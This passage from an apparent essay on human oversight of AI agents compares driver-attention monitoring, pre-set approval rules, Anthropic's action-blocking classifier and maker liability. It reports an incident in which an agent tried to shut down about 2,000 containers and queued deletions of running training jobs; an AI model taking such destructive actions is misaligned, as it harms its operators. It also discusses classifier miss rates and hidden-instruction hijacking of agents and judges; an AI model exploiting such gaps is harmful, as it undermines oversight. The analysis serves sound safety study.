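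The prompt also depends on software that tracks what the agent has done. In a separate test, the software detected 89 percent of violations. When it misses one, the supervisor may see a reassuring description of a harmful action. A supervisor who has learned to trust these descriptions might stop opening the events they describe.

### Rules written in advance

Another way to save attention is to let people settle some decisions before the agent starts. In an experiment from August 2026, Yan had 35 people set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Other participants either approved every action themselves or approved only those an AI model referred to them.

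People who had the AI model's help blocked 54 percent of the unwanted actions, compared with 40 percent for the rule-writers and 60 percent for the people asked to approve each action. Only the difference between the last two groups was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The comparison is also not fully randomised, because Yan recruited some participants later and assigned them all to the rule-writing group.

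Most of the rules postponed the decision until the agent asked. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". When the agent asked, people who had written rules approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions, while people who had to review every action approved only 40 percent. The rule writers may have felt that their rules already protected them. That would resemble blame dilution, except that they would be relying on their own earlier decision. The two approval rates are hard to compare, though, because people who chose "never" for reading private information no longer saw those requests.

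The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but did not reliably save time after counting the minutes spent writing them. They probably would over weeks of use. The "never" rules blocked all 31 unwanted actions they covered, without requiring anyone to stay vigilant. Firm limits can therefore work well, but most people in this experiment were reluctant to set them. People who set limits may also loosen them later to avoid interruptions, as many Claude Code users have done.

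### Watching the supervisor

Cars can monitor drivers for signs of inattention. The NTSB (2026) wrote to the US road safety regulator in April, after its investigation of the two BlueCruise crashes, and recommended that every new car capable of Level 2 driving have a system that can

- warn about short glances away from the road that add up over time;
- tell a real look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it;
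- give the first and later alerts, using more than one kind of signal, at intervals that keep the driver's eyes off the road as little as possible.

The first two recommendations address weaknesses exposed by the crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia. The NTSB made the same recommendations to Ford for its new cars. It also asked Ford to require that automatic emergency braking be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and to restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit while using it. The NTSB cannot compel either the regulator or Ford to comply.

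Independent safety ratings also put pressure on carmakers. Euro NCAP, Europe's car safety programme, gives credit for systems that warn drivers whose short glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 14 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a system that met this standard should have warned him even though he kept glancing back. In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) rates partly automated cars on whether they monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, escalate alerts quickly and slow down if the driver does not respond. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 systems poor, including BlueCruise.

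Better monitoring can correct a driver who looks away, but it measures only where she looks, not what she expects. Some of the Volvo employees on the Swedish test track were looking straight at the obstacle when they hit it. Drivers can also learn how often they need to glance up to avoid an alert. Emergency braking does not have this weakness, which is a good reason to require it along with monitoring.

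Employers could monitor office workers in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay constant, whether people disagree with the agent less as they tire, and whether they ask for more information when more is at stake. The first measure would have exposed the Cigna doctors' rapid denials. It would be less useful for detecting the failure of the programmers who spent minutes examining an agent's code but didn't test the right thing.

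This monitoring is also surveillance, and employers could use the data to judge performance. If staff know short reviews count against them, they can leave the window open for a minute before they click. Planted errors are a better measure because supervisors have to find them to do well. Review times could still show when someone needs a rest. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend scheduled breaks, rotation between tasks and shorter shifts, which address fatigue directly, whether or not tired supervisors feel responsible.

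### Handing the routine checks to a classifier

The classifier that Anthropic made the default in August 2026 blocks actions that seem irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions manually. In October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps.

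The main argument for the switch is that the classifier caught far more of the dangerous commands in the company's experiment than the testers did. Keeping the testers as a second check would have added little, since they rarely caught a command it missed. A classifier also does not get tired. In one incident at Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent that was trying to shut down processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units of running software). The agent had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress.

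Some of Anthropic's other evidence is weaker. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and changes based on its findings reduced the share of attacks the classifier missed from 12 to 7 percent. This is a useful improvement, but the attacks were designed for the test. In another evaluation, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions succeeded. But only about 0.09 percent of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the classifier, so this result mostly reflects the models. Teams that use the classifier complete about 25 percent more code changes, although more productive teams may have been quicker to adopt it.

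Removing the prompts may also remove the last person who feels responsible for each command, since a developer who never saw a command can hardly ask herself whether she should have stopped it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that people remain necessary because only they know what they want. A request such as "fix this bug" does not specify which files the developer would hate to lose, and even a perfect model cannot recover information that nobody gave it. They add that hidden instructions that can fool an agent might also fool the AI model that judges it.

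Wang and colleagues also point out that all 21 agent products they examined in April 2026 relied on people in some way. Anthropic has since weakened this argument from industry practice by making the classifier the default. The researchers' point about intentions is stronger, but it does not require a prompt for every command, because a user can also express her intentions by setting limits before the agent starts. They themselves favour combining automatic filters with human judgement on selected decisions.

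How much responsibility the switch removes depends on how much the prompts preserved. Developers who approved commands without reading them provided little protection, however responsible they felt. Several companies that use the classifier now have engineers review the finished code instead of approving each command. This gives people a more meaningful decision, but the programmers who reviewed finished code in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment missed most of its silent defects. A review at the end also comes too late to stop an agent from deleting a database.

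The remaining human decisions may become harder. A developer who returns to manual approval after twenty blocks is handling an unusually risky session, perhaps with little recent practice at reading commands. This is another example of Bainbridge's irony of automation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. That seems right if these reviews are rare enough for people to take them seriously. The German screening programme faces a similar choice about the mammograms its AI tags as "normal".

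### Making the maker pay

If people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors, the law could place more of the responsibility on the company that built the agent. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach for cars that qualify as self-driving. It generally protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes an authorised company responsible.

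The maker has a stronger incentive to prevent errors than any single supervisor does. Suppose customers run a million commands a day with an agent, one in 2,000 is harmful, and each harmful command costs $10,000. The expected loss is $5 million a day. A maker that had to pay it would gain $2.5 million a day by halving the error rate. A developer who bore the whole loss from her own commands would gain $2.50 from each check. The maker also sees failures across many customers, so it can discover a problem that each customer meets only once.

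Holding the maker liable could weaken supervision, because a user who knows that someone else will pay has less reason to check the agent's work. It would also be unfair if the user had ignored a clear warning or given the agent access it did not need. Dividing the damages between them, as the jury did in the Tesla case, gives both some reason to be careful. But a company may respond by labelling its product as one the user must supervise at all times, as carmakers can already do by offering Level 2 systems instead of Level 3.
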